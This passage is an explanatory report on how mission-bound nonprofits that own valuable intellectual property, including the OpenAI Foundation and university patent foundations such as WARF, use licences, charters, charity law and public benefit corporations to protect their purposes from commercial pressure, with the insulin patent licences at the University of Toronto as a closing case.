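# How nonprofits that own valuable intellectual property keep or lose their missions under commercial pressure

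## What these nonprofits own and what can bind them

A nonprofit has no owners, but some nonprofits own property of great commercial value. A university foundation may own the patent on a drug, a software foundation a well-known browser, and an AI charity a large part of a company that builds AI models. Such property can earn far more than the nonprofit needs for its own work. Investors, business partners, managers and staff with shares all stand to gain if the nonprofit treats the property as an ordinary company would. These nonprofits are mission-bound, meaning the law requires them to use their assets for the purpose in their founding documents. For about a century, founders and lawyers have tried to protect such purposes from commercial pressure with devices ranging from conditions in patent licences to vetoes over the release of an AI model. Some of these devices made an organisation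 give up money, while others disappeared once they became expensive.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the maker of ChatGPT, began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with interests in the company worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), a Slashdot post, excerpts the *New York Times* report of these figures, which come from a tax filing the newspaper obtained. About $140.2 billion of the total was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. The increase came from OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025, which exchanged capped profit interests for ordinary shares.

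Almost all of this wealth is a stake in one company rather than cash. The company was valued at $852 billion when it took the first step towards selling shares to the public, as *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported. It was losing money and needed enormous amounts of capital. The charity therefore grows richer when the company sells more and sells sooner, and the investors the company depends on want the same thing.

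### The assets and three ways to earn from them

Forms of intellectual property differ in how long the owner can control their use. A patent lets its holder stop others from making or selling an invention for about twenty years. Copyright covers written works, including software code, and lasts for decades. A trademark protects a name or logo for as long as the owner keeps using it. A trade secret lasts until somebody discloses it. A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, which developers protect mainly through secrecy and contracts with customers. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it at any time, but no one can recall the file once it is public.

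A nonprofit can make money from such an asset in three main ways. It can license the asset, keeping ownership while others pay a fee (a royalty) to use it, and it can attach conditions to the license. It can sell the asset, which brings in the money at once but leaves the nonprofit no say beyond what the sale contract reserves. Or it can put the asset in a company and sell shares in that company. The nonprofit may then keep the deciding votes, but the other shareholders have a claim on the profits.

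Tax has little effect on the choice. American charities owe tax on income from businesses unrelated to their purpose, but the *Internal Revenue Code* excludes royalties, dividends and most gains from the sale of property from that income. However, if a charity licenses a patent to a company it controls, the royalty is taxable to the extent that it reduces the company's own taxable business income. Dividends from the same company remain untaxed because the company pays them out of profits on which it has already owed tax.

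### What charity law requires

According to the IRS, the US federal tax agency, a tax-exempt charity must exist and operate exclusively for exempt purposes such as education, science or relief of the poor, and none of its earnings may go to insiders. An insider who takes an excessive benefit may owe a special tax on it, as may the managers who agreed to the deal. Legal scholars call the ban on paying out profits the nondistribution constraint, and *Charity Law's Essentials* reports that discussions of charity law have treated it as the essential way to keep a charity to its mission.

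The ban on distributing profits is a weaker protection than it may appear, at least for the missions that matter most here, because it controls only who receives the money. A charity could release a dangerous product and still comply fully with the ban by putting all the proceeds into research.

Directors owe the charity fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. They must take reasonable care, put the charity's interest above their own and stay within its purpose. Usually only a state attorney general can sue over a breach. These duties allow directors to let a valuable asset earn nothing if the purpose requires it, but they can also favour selling it. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) points out that the duty of prudence requires American foundations to spread their investments and avoid excessive risk.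 A foundation whose whole fortune is in one patent or one company therefore has a legitimate legal reason to sell. How much the purpose constrains directors also depends on its wording. OpenAI's founders stated theirs as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work, benefits all of humanity. Directors could cite that sentence to justify either delaying a launch or speeding it up.

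Charities may own taxable companies, and Eldar and Ørberg give two reasons why they do. First, a charity that runs a plainly commercial business itself may lose its tax exemption. Second, a charity cannot sell shares in itself, because a share is a claim on profits and the nondistribution constraint forbids such claims. A company owned by the charity can sell shares and lawfully pay profits to the private investors who hold them.

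The IRS accepts this arrangement if the company is a real and separate business. Its *Private Letter Ruling 201503018* (2015) concerned a tax-exempt university that had set up a wholly owned company to develop and license teaching software. The company was to have its own management, premises, records and accounts, while the university would use only the ordinary rights of a shareholder. The IRS agreed that, on those facts, the company's activities would not count as the university's and would not harm its exemption. This separation is no problem for a university that wants income, but it is awkward for a charity that wants to supervise a risky technology, because the safest way for the charity to protect its tax status is to stay out of the company's daily decisions.

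### The public benefit corporation

The company that the charity controls may be an ordinary corporation, whose directors ultimately work for the shareholders' financial gain. Since 2013, Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has also offered the public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI's operating company and its rival Anthropic are both PBCs. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter.

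A charity's directors serve its purpose and treat money as a means to it. In a PBC, the purpose is one of three considerations the directors must balance, and the statute does not fix how much weight it gets. The same subchapter makes this duty hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. They satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every person of sound judgment would reject. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

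Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over a failure to balance. In a private company worth $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. If the company lists on an exchange, a holding of $2 million is enough, so a public offering lets many more shareholders sue, though it also adds to the commercial pressure.

The first court decision on these duties came thirteen years after the statute. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a private PBC that needed capital and turned to two existing investors, one of whom had two nominees on its board. A committee of independent directors negotiated terms that would raise the investors' share of the company from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must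 seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders when they sell control. On 29 July 2026 the court dismissed the claims. It held that a PBC's directors must balance the three interests even when they sell control, so they cannot seek only the best value for shareholders.

That ruling supports reading the PBC form as permission for a board to turn down money for the sake of its mission, but it does little to help anyone force an unwilling board to do so. The plaintiffs complained mainly about price, so the court did not have to decide how much weight a board must give a public benefit. The statutory protection it relied on also covers any informed and disinterested balance, including one that gives the mission very little weight.

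### Control rights and cash-flow rights

A company's owner usually has both control rights (powers to appoint directors, veto decisions or amend the rules) and cash-flow rights (claims on profits or on the proceeds of a sale). The company's charter can separate the two almost completely.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year. A trust holds 1% of the cash-flow rights and appoints every director, while an investment fund holds the other 99% and appoints none. A safety test would delay the next product and cost $200 million in profit. If the trust's directors order the test, the trust loses $2 million and the fund loses $198 million. The fund can protest or refuse to invest again, but it cannot stop them. If the trust instead held 99% of the cash-flow rights and appointed no directors, it would receive $990 million in a normal year but could not order the test. That arrangement would be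 better for a trust that exists to pay for cancer research, but a trust that exists to keep the product safe would lose its only means of doing so.

The clothing company Patagonia uses a similar split. As Patagonia announced in *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022), a trust received 2% of the stock and all the votes, and a nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective received 98% of the stock, no votes and an expected dividend of roughly $100 million a year. Because the founding family guides the trust, Fortune (2022) objected to reports that the family had given the company away, arguing that it had given away the profits but kept control. Eldar and Ørberg attribute the split to tax, since the Holdfast Collective does not manage the business and its dividends therefore count as passive income, on which it owes no tax.

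A nonprofit's votes give it less control over a company that depends on someone else's money. Eldar and Ørberg argue that an outside investor with a minority stake can steer a company that a nonprofit formally controls if the investor makes large donations to the nonprofit, or if the company cannot get capital, partners or staff without the investor's goodwill. They are therefore more concerned about a charity's independence from co-investors than about its independence from donors, which American law concentrates on by limiting how much of a business a donor-funded foundation may own. Their main evidence on missions like OpenAI's is the November 2023 dispute between OpenAI's board and its chief executive. One case cannot show how often investors gain this kind of influence, but the mechanism is plausible wherever a technology needs a lot of capital.

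Hwang and Lund (2025) take a more hopeful view in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. Nonprofit-run businesses survive and even thrive in industries from brewing to AI although no shareholders control them, and they attribute this to the organisations' sense of purpose. If they are right, formal safeguards may matter less than the people whom a purpose attracts. But commercial success is poor evidence that a nonprofit has kept to its mission, because a business can thrive without doing so.

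### When a safeguard is binding

Almost every organisation with a mission can produce a document meant to protect it. In the rest of this report, a safeguard is binding if it made the organisation give up money or speed in a documented case and the organisation could not easily remove it. Applying this test requires finding an actual decision that the safeguard changed, then finding out who could have removed the safeguard and what they would have lost by doing so.

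Some of these constraints are much harder to remove than others. A board can repeal its own policy at its next meeting. The PBC subchapter sets no special vote for deleting a public benefit from the charter, so unless the charter is stricter, the board and a majority of the voting stock can do it. Anyone who already holds those votes can make the change with almost no difficulty. A right held by an outsider is harder to remove, because the outsider can refuse or ask for payment. Some legal duties can change only with the consent of a court or a public official.

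A nonprofit can also get around a safeguard without removing it. The ban on distributing profits is about as firm as such rules get, and it prevented OpenAI's founders from raising share capital through the charity. They left the ban in place and formed a subsidiary to which it did not apply. A fair test of a safeguard therefore has to consider how hard it is to get around as well as how hard it is to abolish.

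The test can underrate safeguards that nobody has yet had reason to use. A veto may go unused because managers never propose anything they expect its holder to block, or because the holder would never dare to use it, and outsiders can't tell which. An unused veto is therefore unproven rather than failed. The test can also give a safeguard credit it doesn't deserve, since an organisation that delays a product may have done so for commercial reasons.

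Whether a nonprofit keeps its mission depends as much on the kind of mission as on the safeguard. A safety mission is a stated duty to prevent harm from the technology itself. Most older nonprofits with valuable intellectual property had a duty to fund research, to keep a medicine cheap and widely available, or to keep software open. When the mission is to fund research, profit mostly serves it, and disputes are usually about how much of the profit to pay out and when. Keeping a medicine accessible or software open costs money, but outsiders can check whether the nonprofit is doing it because prices and source code are public. A safety mission may require the nonprofit to hold back a product that customers want in order to prevent an accident, and if this succeeds, nobody can point to the accident it prevented.

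Eldar and Ørberg draw a similar line between companies that a nonprofit holds for income and companies that it holds to carry out its mission directly. Certification can confirm that a lender really serves poor borrowers, but they doubt it would work for the responsible use of AI, because the benefit is so hard to define and measure. They also read OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as an apparent move from a company held for its mission towards one held for income. If they are right, the foundation's $167 billion measures its capacity to make grants but is a poor guide to its power to slow the company down. In Eldar and Ørberg's account, long-lived European companies still controlled by foundations, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, maximise their cash flows much as their competitors do. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of what a foundation would do if its mission required the company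 to hold back a profitable product.

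## University patent foundations and the pull of licence income

The first American organisations set up to hold patents for the public good came from scientists who wanted industry to use their inventions but did not want to run a business. Frederick Cottrell, a chemist at the University of California, invented the electrostatic precipitator, which gives the dust in chimney smoke an electric charge and pulls it onto metal plates. Smelters and cement works would pay for it, and Cottrell wanted the income to support other scientists' research, so he offered his patents to the Smithsonian Institution. The Smithsonian did not want to manage patents itself, but in 1912 its secretary helped him found a separate company in New York called Research Corporation. The company's charter barred dividends and committed its profits to research. Its grants later helped Ernest Lawrence build the cyclotron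 and Robert Goddard develop rockets.

Cottrell had considered giving the patents to his own university but decided against it. He expected that if one university made money this way, trustees elsewhere would copy it. He thought universities would then compete for income and keep their science secret.

In the 1920s, Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, found that ultraviolet light adds vitamin D to food. Vitamin D prevents the bone disease rickets. The university did not want to take on the patent, so in 1925 a group of alumni formed a separate nonprofit, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), to hold it. WARF chose which food and drug makers could use the process and on what terms, invested the royalties, and gave grants to the university. Its investments have since grown to billions of dollars. WARF became the model for technology-transfer foundations,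 which hold and license a university's patents and pass the income to research.

Having a separate foundation manage the patents protected professors from the temptation to get rich and spared universities from running a business. It did much less to restrain the foundation, whose job was to earn money from the patents. A university could also end the arrangement when enough money was at stake. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had let Research Corporation manage its patents since 1937. In the early 1960s they disagreed over how to license magnetic-core memory, which most computers of the time used, after Research Corporation demanded a royalty that IBM refused to pay. MIT took over the negotiations and settled with IBM for $13 million in 1964. Other universities opened their own licensing offices over the next two decades, and in 1987 Research Corporation moved its patent business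 into a separate organisation.

### From disclosure to royalty

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 turned university licensing from an occasional activity into a routine one. Before the act, the federal government generally owned inventions made with its research money (Palmer, 2026, *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*). The act lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep the patents. Universities now own about 60% of the patents on inventions that benefited from federal funding, and the government owns about 9%.

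If a Stanford professor with a federal grant finds a compound that slows tumour growth, the professor reports it to the university's licensing office in an invention disclosure. The university must tell the funding agency within two months and then has up to two years to decide whether to keep the rights. If it keeps them, it must apply for a patent, and the government receives a free licence to use the invention for its own purposes. The office then looks for a company willing to develop the drug. A typical licence includes a payment at signing, further payments when the drug passes set stages of testing, and a royalty on sales.

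If the drug sells $50 million a year and the royalty is 2%, the university receives $1 million. Under Stanford's long-standing policy, the licensing office first takes 15%, or $150,000, for its running costs, and then recovers what it spent on the patent. If it spent $100,000, that leaves $750,000, which is split equally among the inventor, the inventor's department and the inventor's school, at $250,000 each.

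Most inventions never get this far. Iowa State University's *Technology Transfer Lifecycle* (2025) lists 101 disclosures, 48 US patents, and 57 new licences and options (paid rights to take a licence later) in a single fiscal year, along with 108 agreements that were yielding income. These figures don't track one set of inventions over time, but they give a sense of how much work an office does for each deal.

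The act includes rules that protect the mission. A nonprofit must share royalties with the inventor and spend what is left, after expenses, on research or education. It also needs the agency's consent to transfer the patent, unless the recipient is an organisation that manages patents, such as WARF. Like the ban on distributing profits, these rules control where the money goes but put few limits on how the university earns it.

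Congress gave the public a separate protection, known as march-in rights. GAO, Congress's auditor, describes them in *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026). The agency that funded an invention can require the university or its licensee to license the invention to somebody else, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse. The funding agency must first find that at least one of four conditions holds: nobody is taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use, a health or safety need remains unmet, the owner has not met federal requirements for public use, or a licensee has broken the rules on manufacturing in the United States.

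Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to use march-in rights, most of them about the price of drugs and other medical technologies, and have declined every one. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug based on University of California research that could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year. The health department replied in 2023 that the drug was widely available, and that the procedure would take too long to lower the price before the patents ran out. GAO notes that no court has interpreted the power. Several of the organisations GAO interviewed still valued march-in rights as leverage. They may provide some, but the threat cannot be strong when agencies have declined to carry it out for more than forty years.

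March-in rights would also do little for a safety mission even if agencies used them freely, because they let an agency widen access to an invention but not restrict it. A university that kept a federally funded invention off the market because it was dangerous might even meet the first condition for a march-in, since it would be taking no steps towards practical use.

### A few large earners

The main record of university licensing is an annual survey by AUTM, the association of people who work in licensing offices. Its results for 2025 came out in July 2026. *US university, research institution licensing stays strong amid patent retreat* (Ritti, 2026) reports that universities and research institutions signed more deals and formed more startups than in 2024, but filed 40% fewer foreign patent applications. Agarwal's *From Lab to Marketplace* gives AUTM's counts for 2025 as 761 new products,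 1,095 startups and 13,729 patent applications.

Licence income is much less steady than licensing activity. In a webinar on the 2024 survey, AUTM (2025) reported that gross licence income had fallen by about 24% in a year and that running royalties, the payments tied to a product's sales, had fallen by 40%. John Miner, who chairs the association's metrics committee, attributed much of the drop to the end of unusually large Covid-related payments. Harvard's commercialization revenue fell from $107 million to $54 million in fiscal 2024, according to Axios' *Lutnick wants U.S. to profit from university patents* (2025). A licensing office has strong reasons to defend its main products when one or two of them can halve a rich university's licence income.

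The differences between universities are larger still. The University of Utah ranked ninth in the country in 2025 with $55.3 million, according to the university's *The U remains a pathfinder for tech commercialization*. Texas A&M Innovation's *FY25 Highlights* reports $8 million for a university system that handled 271 disclosures that year. The University of South Alabama took in $16,108 in fiscal 2025 and $121,902 over six years, an average of about $20,000 a year.

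Walter Valdivia measured this concentration in a 2013 study for the Brookings Institution. In 2012, the top 5% of universities by licence income received about half of the total, and the top 10% received nearly three quarters. Over the previous twenty years, on average, 87% of licensing offices did not earn enough to cover their costs. The National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026) finds that most universities still do not fully recover the cost of running an office, though it gives no percentage. It also warns that AUTM's data are incomplete, because only 204 of the 338 institutions invited to the 2024 survey replied.

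Most universities therefore pay for staff and patent lawyers every year in the hope of one very profitable invention. Some of the few that get one sell the right to future royalties for a lump sum. The average university's patents earn almost nothing, so it could be generous with them and lose little income. The prospect of licence income seriously tests the missions of the few institutions that own, or believe they own, a patent worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

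### WARF's stem cell patents and its suit against Apple

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) obtained patents broad enough to cover the cells themselves as well as Thomson's method of making them. Anyone in the United States who worked with such cells therefore needed WARF's permission, even if they had derived them independently. WARF had also given the biotechnology company Geron, which had paid for Thomson's work on human cells, exclusive commercial rights to several types of cell grown from the stem cells.

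WARF soon came into conflict with Geron and with scientists. It sued Geron in 2001 to stop the company from claiming more cell types, and a settlement the next year narrowed Geron's exclusive rights. The settlement helped other companies, but it also left WARF with more rights to license. Academic laboratories paid about $5,000 for cells and had to accept restrictions on sharing them. Companies paid far more, and WARF held that a company needed a licence even to sponsor stem cell research at a university. When California began planning a $3 billion programme of public stem cell research, WARF indicated that it would expect a share of the state's income from the programme.

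In July 2006 two nonprofits, the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights and the Public Patent Foundation, asked the US patent office to re-examine three of the patents. Jeanne Loring, a stem cell scientist, supported them and argued that Thomson's method had been obvious to people in the field. The office agreed to re-examine the patents. In January 2007, before it had ruled, WARF relaxed its terms. Companies could now sponsor research at universities and other nonprofits without a licence, academic scientists could share cells with one another more freely, and California's research agency and its nonprofit grantees would not need to pay.

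The patent office rejected the patents in a preliminary ruling in 2007 but upheld them in 2008, after WARF had narrowed some of the claims. The challengers continued to fight one of the three until 2014, when a federal appeals court held that they could not bring the case because the patent had done them no concrete harm. WARF had given up some income on patents that it ultimately kept. The timing suggests that it was responding to outside pressure, but doesn't show whether that pressure came from the legal challenge or from the complaints scientists were making at the same time. Nothing in WARF's charter required the change. WARF also kept what was probably the most valuable part of the patents, the fees from companies that developed their own products.

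WARF faced much less opposition from scientists when it sued Apple in 2014. The patent covered a circuit, designed at Wisconsin, that helps a processor predict which instructions it can safely run early. A jury awarded WARF $234 million in 2015, and the trial judge raised the total to $506 million in 2017, more than nine times the annual revenue that Axios reported for Harvard. A federal appeals court reversed the verdict in 2018, finding that no reasonable jury could have concluded from the evidence that Apple's chips used the patented method. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, and in 2024 the appeals court also ruled for Apple in a second suit over later chips.

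The Apple suit fit WARF's mission of raising money for research at Wisconsin, and $506 million would have paid for a great deal of it. The same charter supported high fees for stem cells, which made other people's research harder. A foundation that serves one university has a duty to that university, and its founding documents may give it little reason to consider the effect on laboratories elsewhere. Large suits of this kind continue. Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports that Moderna tried and failed to use Northwestern University's licence with the federal government to escape the university's suit over the company's Covid vaccine.

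### Yale and stavudine

Yale's dispute over the HIV drug stavudine began with the university's patent on using an existing compound to treat HIV. Two Yale pharmacologists, William Prusoff and Tai-Shun Lin, had found that the compound stopped the virus from multiplying. Yale gave an exclusive licence to the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold the drug as Zerit. By 2000 Yale was earning roughly $40 million a year from it, most of the university's licence income.

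Yale also held a patent in South Africa, where millions of people had HIV and very few could pay for treatment. In February 2001 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières asked Yale to let it import a cheap generic version of the drug. Yale replied that only Bristol-Myers Squibb, its exclusive licensee, could agree. Yale's reading of the contract was probably correct, since it had kept no right to make an exception for poor countries.

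Law students led by Amy Kapczynski organised a campus campaign, and Prusoff publicly supported them although he received a share of the royalties. In March, about a month after the charity's request, Bristol-Myers Squibb announced that it would not enforce the patent in South Africa and would cut the price there to 15 cents a day. It later agreed not to sue a South African company that wanted to make a generic version.

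The concession mattered a great deal to patients but cost Yale very little, because almost all of Zerit's sales were in rich countries, where neither the price nor the royalty changed. The company also had other reasons to give way, as drug makers were then facing worldwide criticism for suing the South African government over its medicines law. The case is therefore good evidence that publicity can widen access when little income is at stake, but weak evidence about what a university would do if access threatened most of its royalties.

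The students' campaign grew into Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, which presses universities to write access terms into licences before they sign them. In 2007 a group of research institutions, including Yale and WARF, published nine principles for licensing, one of which is that universities should consider the needs of neglected patients. The principles are voluntary. An access clause in the original licence would have been much stronger, because it would have let Yale allow generic imports without asking its licensee.

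### The case for exclusive licences

Universities have a serious argument for signing exclusive licences. An early discovery may need a decade of work and hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone can sell it, and most such projects fail. A company that pays for the trials wants to know that a competitor cannot copy the result. C4IP (2025), a coalition that campaigns for stronger patent rights, argues that a licence backed by the university's ownership of the patent makes this risk acceptable to companies. On this view, letting everyone use a patent can mean that no company develops the drug, so the patients a low price is meant to help never get it.

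Defenders of the Bayh-Dole Act usually compare patent licensing before and after 1980. Palmer notes that before then, companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held. A point that the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg made in 1996 weakens the comparison. Many of those patents came from defence contractors who could have kept the rights and chose not to, so they were disproportionately for inventions that industry did not want.

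The same problem affects the larger economic figures. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which lobbies for the act, published a report in September 2026 that credits the licensing of university and nonprofit research with $3.3 trillion of economic output since 1996. The data are self-reported, and the total is too low, according to the report. Even if the total is right, it measures how much economic activity followed from licensed inventions, not how much would have happened if universities had licensed the same inventions to everyone.

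Some of the most successful university patents were open to all. Stanford and the University of California licensed the basic method of genetic engineering, invented by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, to any company that would pay a modest fee. More than 400 companies did, and the universities earned about $255 million. Non-exclusive licences are now more common than exclusive ones, at about 6,000 a year to about 2,000, according to AUTM. Miner linked their growth to software, which is cheap to copy and rarely needs an investor protected by exclusive rights.

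Zhang (2025), in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*, cites a 2018 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* which argued that exclusive licences hold back biomedical research because they keep other scientists from using new basic knowledge. This argument applies well to WARF's early stem cell terms but less well to a single drug compound, which is closer to a finished product than to a tool that every laboratory needs. Exclusivity seems easier to defend when an invention is useless without an expensive trial than when other researchers could use it at once.

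Axios reports that Harvard and other universities tend to put licence income back into research, as the law requires for federally funded inventions. But most licensing offices do not cover their costs, so only a minority of universities can defend licensing as a way to fund research. The rest can justify their offices only by getting products to the public, and that goal gives them little reason to hold out for the highest fee.

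### The federal claim on patent income

In 2025 the US government began to ask for a share. On 8 August the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Harvard's president, accusing the university of breaching its obligations on federally funded inventions. *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, by the law firm MBHB, explains that the letter relied on two powers. The march-in power allows the government to license Harvard's patents to others. The second power allows it to take ownership of an invention if a university failed to report it, or to claim the rights to it, on time. The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration* reports that the government also ordered a full review of Harvard's federally funded research programmes.

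The letter came during a wider conflict in which the administration had cut off Harvard's research grants, so it is hard to read as ordinary patent enforcement. Agencies had declined for decades to use march-in rights to help patients who could not afford a drug, yet a department began the march-in process against Harvard.

A month later Lutnick made a much broader demand. Axios' *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* (2025) describes an interview in which he said the government should share in the money from patents it had helped to fund. Zhang reports that he wanted half of the profit and proposed to start with a few universities, then reach a "master deal" with the rest. He said the proceeds would pay for Social Security, the national pension system.

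Taking half of universities' licence income would raise far less than Lutnick suggested. Half of the University of Utah's 2025 licence income would be less than $28 million, and only eight institutions in the survey earned more than Utah. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that supports the Bayh-Dole Act, calculated that the government already receives twenty times as much in tax from university research parks as it would from half of all university royalties. Lutnick's principle is easier to defend, because taxpayers carry much of the early risk and a private investor who did so would expect a share. The Bayh-Dole Coalition replied that Congress had considered a similar share when it drafted the act and dropped it after agencies warned that it would discourage licensing.

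The Commerce Department put part of the idea into practice. According to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2025), one of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued a call for research proposals on 24 September 2025 in which it reserved the right to require royalties or other revenue from the winners. Such a condition is easier to impose than a general tax on patents, because a university that wants the grant has to accept it.

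By late 2026 the broader campaign had achieved little. GAO reported in February, six months after the letter to Harvard, that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. NIST also had no date for finishing its 2023 draft guidance, which would let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to march in. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported the guidance, but every university that commented opposed it. UC Irvine's *COGR News Digest* records that Lutnick, also in February, told a Senate panel he had dropped a separate idea to charge fees on all US patents based on their value. *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* (Moody, 2026) reports that Harvard and the administration were still in a federal appeals court in October over research funding and international students.

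The Bayh-Dole Act is still under pressure. *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) argues against recent proposals to manage federal research like a government venture fund. New York City has meanwhile tried negotiating a public share of the profits. In October 2026 it awarded New York University $29.2 million towards a quantum technology laboratory, and the university will add $255 million. *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer* (Custer, 2026) describes the arrangement as giving the city a share of revenue and a say in the project. The university knew those terms before it took the money, whereas Lutnick's demand would also apply to inventions that universities had patented under the old rules.

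A federal share would weaken the one outside protection that patients now have, at least on paper, which is federal agencies' power to march in against an overpriced drug. The government would collect half of the university's royalties on that drug, and royalties usually rise with the price, so it would lose money whenever it used the power to bring the price down.

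## Safety conditions written into patent licences

March-in rights let the government widen access to an invention but not restrict how people use it. A patent owner can do both, because nobody may use the invention without the owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. A university could let a company make a drug only if an independent laboratory tests every batch. It could also let a seed company edit the genes of crops but not those of wild insects. OpenAI similarly excluded artificial general intelligence from Microsoft's licence.

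### How a licence condition works

A safety condition is usually stronger as a limit on what a patent licence permits than as a promise by the licensee. Suppose a university wants to keep a seed company from editing wild insects. It can have the company promise not to, or it can license the patent for crops only. If the company breaks a promise, the university may have only a claim for breach of contract, and it would struggle to show that it had lost any money. If the licence covers only crops, a company that edits wild insects is infringing the patent, and the university can ask a court to stop it.

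If a licence requires the licensee to test a product, the patent owner has to check that the tests take place. The licence has to give the owner a right to inspect the factory, take samples and see records, and somebody has to pay for the inspectors. *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* (Scheinerman and Sherkow, 2021) stresses that owners must enforce their patents themselves, usually by suing. A nonprofit that does this bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

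Conditions can also get lost as rights pass from one company to another. If a licensee can grant sublicences, the original licence must require the licensee to include the same condition in every sublicence. Buyers of the product are harder to bind, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a patent owner cannot use the patent to control a product after an authorised sale. Any later restriction has to come from a contract with the buyer.

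When a licensee breaks a condition, the owner normally gives notice, allows time to fix the breach, and ends the licence if the licensee does not fix it. If the company keeps using the invention, the owner has to sue. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision, an owner who wins such a suit does not automatically get an order against further use, and the court may award a royalty instead. A royalty is no use to an owner who wants the activity to stop. The conditions also lose their legal backing when the patent expires.

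These conditions restrain the licensee, but the nonprofit that wrote them can usually waive them, perhaps for a higher fee. A safety clause is therefore weak evidence of the nonprofit's own commitment unless the nonprofit gave something up to keep it.

### Insulin and the University of Toronto

In January 1922 doctors in Toronto injected Leonard Thompson, a boy close to death from diabetes, with an extract of cattle pancreas that contained insulin, and he recovered. Frederick Banting, Charles Best and James Collip had developed the extract in a University of Toronto department headed by John Macleod. Early extracts varied from batch to batch, which made them dangerous. Grant explains in *Certification of Insulin* that too small a dose can lead to a diabetic coma and even death, and too large a dose to insulin shock.

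Doctors of the time considered it unethical to profit from a medical patent, and Banting at first refused to put his name on one. The inventors resolved this by giving their rights to the University of Toronto for one dollar. In a letter of April 1922, quoted in the university's *The Manufacture of Insulin*, they and two colleagues wrote that the patent would serve only to stop anyone else from taking one out, so that anybody would be free to make insulin.

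*Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) describes how the university's Insulin Committee, made up of governors and scientists, soon used patent licences to regulate an industry that no government yet regulated effectively. A company that wanted a licence had to answer a questionnaire about its factory, scientists and supply of animal glands. The committee turned down several applicants because they were too poorly equipped. In 1923 it twice refused the Digestive Ferments Company of Detroit, which made a different pancreatic extract that patients might have confused with insulin.

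A licensed company had to test the strength of each lot of insulin and then send a sample to Toronto, where the committee's laboratory tested it again. The company also had to send samples from every finished batch, and it could not publish literature about the drug without approval. If the committee thought the price too high, three auditors would decide, and the company had to accept their figure or give up the licence. Toronto charged a royalty of 5% of sales. According to the University of Toronto, the inventors had recommended that this money pay for testing before any went to research.

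#### The dispute with Eli Lilly

Toronto could not make enough insulin itself, so in May 1922 it gave the American drug company Eli Lilly an exclusive one-year licence to work out large-scale production. Lilly quickly improved the process and in September applied for its own US patent without telling the committee. The licence required Lilly to hand over its patents on improvements in every country except the United States, which was by far the largest market. Toronto's patent adviser, Charles Riches, concluded that Lilly's application could give the company a monopoly on American insulin made by any method.

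That would have left Toronto's safety conditions with very little force. The university pressed Lilly to narrow its application but failed, then backed a rival application from Shaffer, a St Louis researcher who had developed a similar method. Lilly gave way and handed its patent to the university. It also proposed that every future licensee do the same, so that no competitor could shut Lilly out. The committee adopted this patent pool in April 1923. Lilly asked to keep its exclusive rights until January 1924 to recover its investment, but the committee refused.

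Cassier and Sinding think Lilly gave in because it wanted to keep working with the Toronto scientists and did not want a public fight with the discoverers of insulin. Lilly's early start also gave it a lasting lead over its competitors. Toronto's bargaining power therefore came partly from its reputation and its knowledge of the drug. A less famous patent owner might have lost control through the same gap in the contract.

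Britain's Medical Research Council criticised the royalty. The council, a government body, had taken over Toronto's British rights and charged no royalties. It argued that patients would bear the cost, and that controlling the industry was the only good reason to patent a medicine. Toronto replied that it tested American companies' insulin for free, whereas British companies paid for their tests. The council had identified a real conflict of interest, since the committee earned money from the sale of every lot it approved. But Grant, who ran insulin testing at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called Toronto's control of potency commendable, and wrote that the agency had not needed its own facilities for reliable insulin tests before 1941.

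#### From licence to federal law

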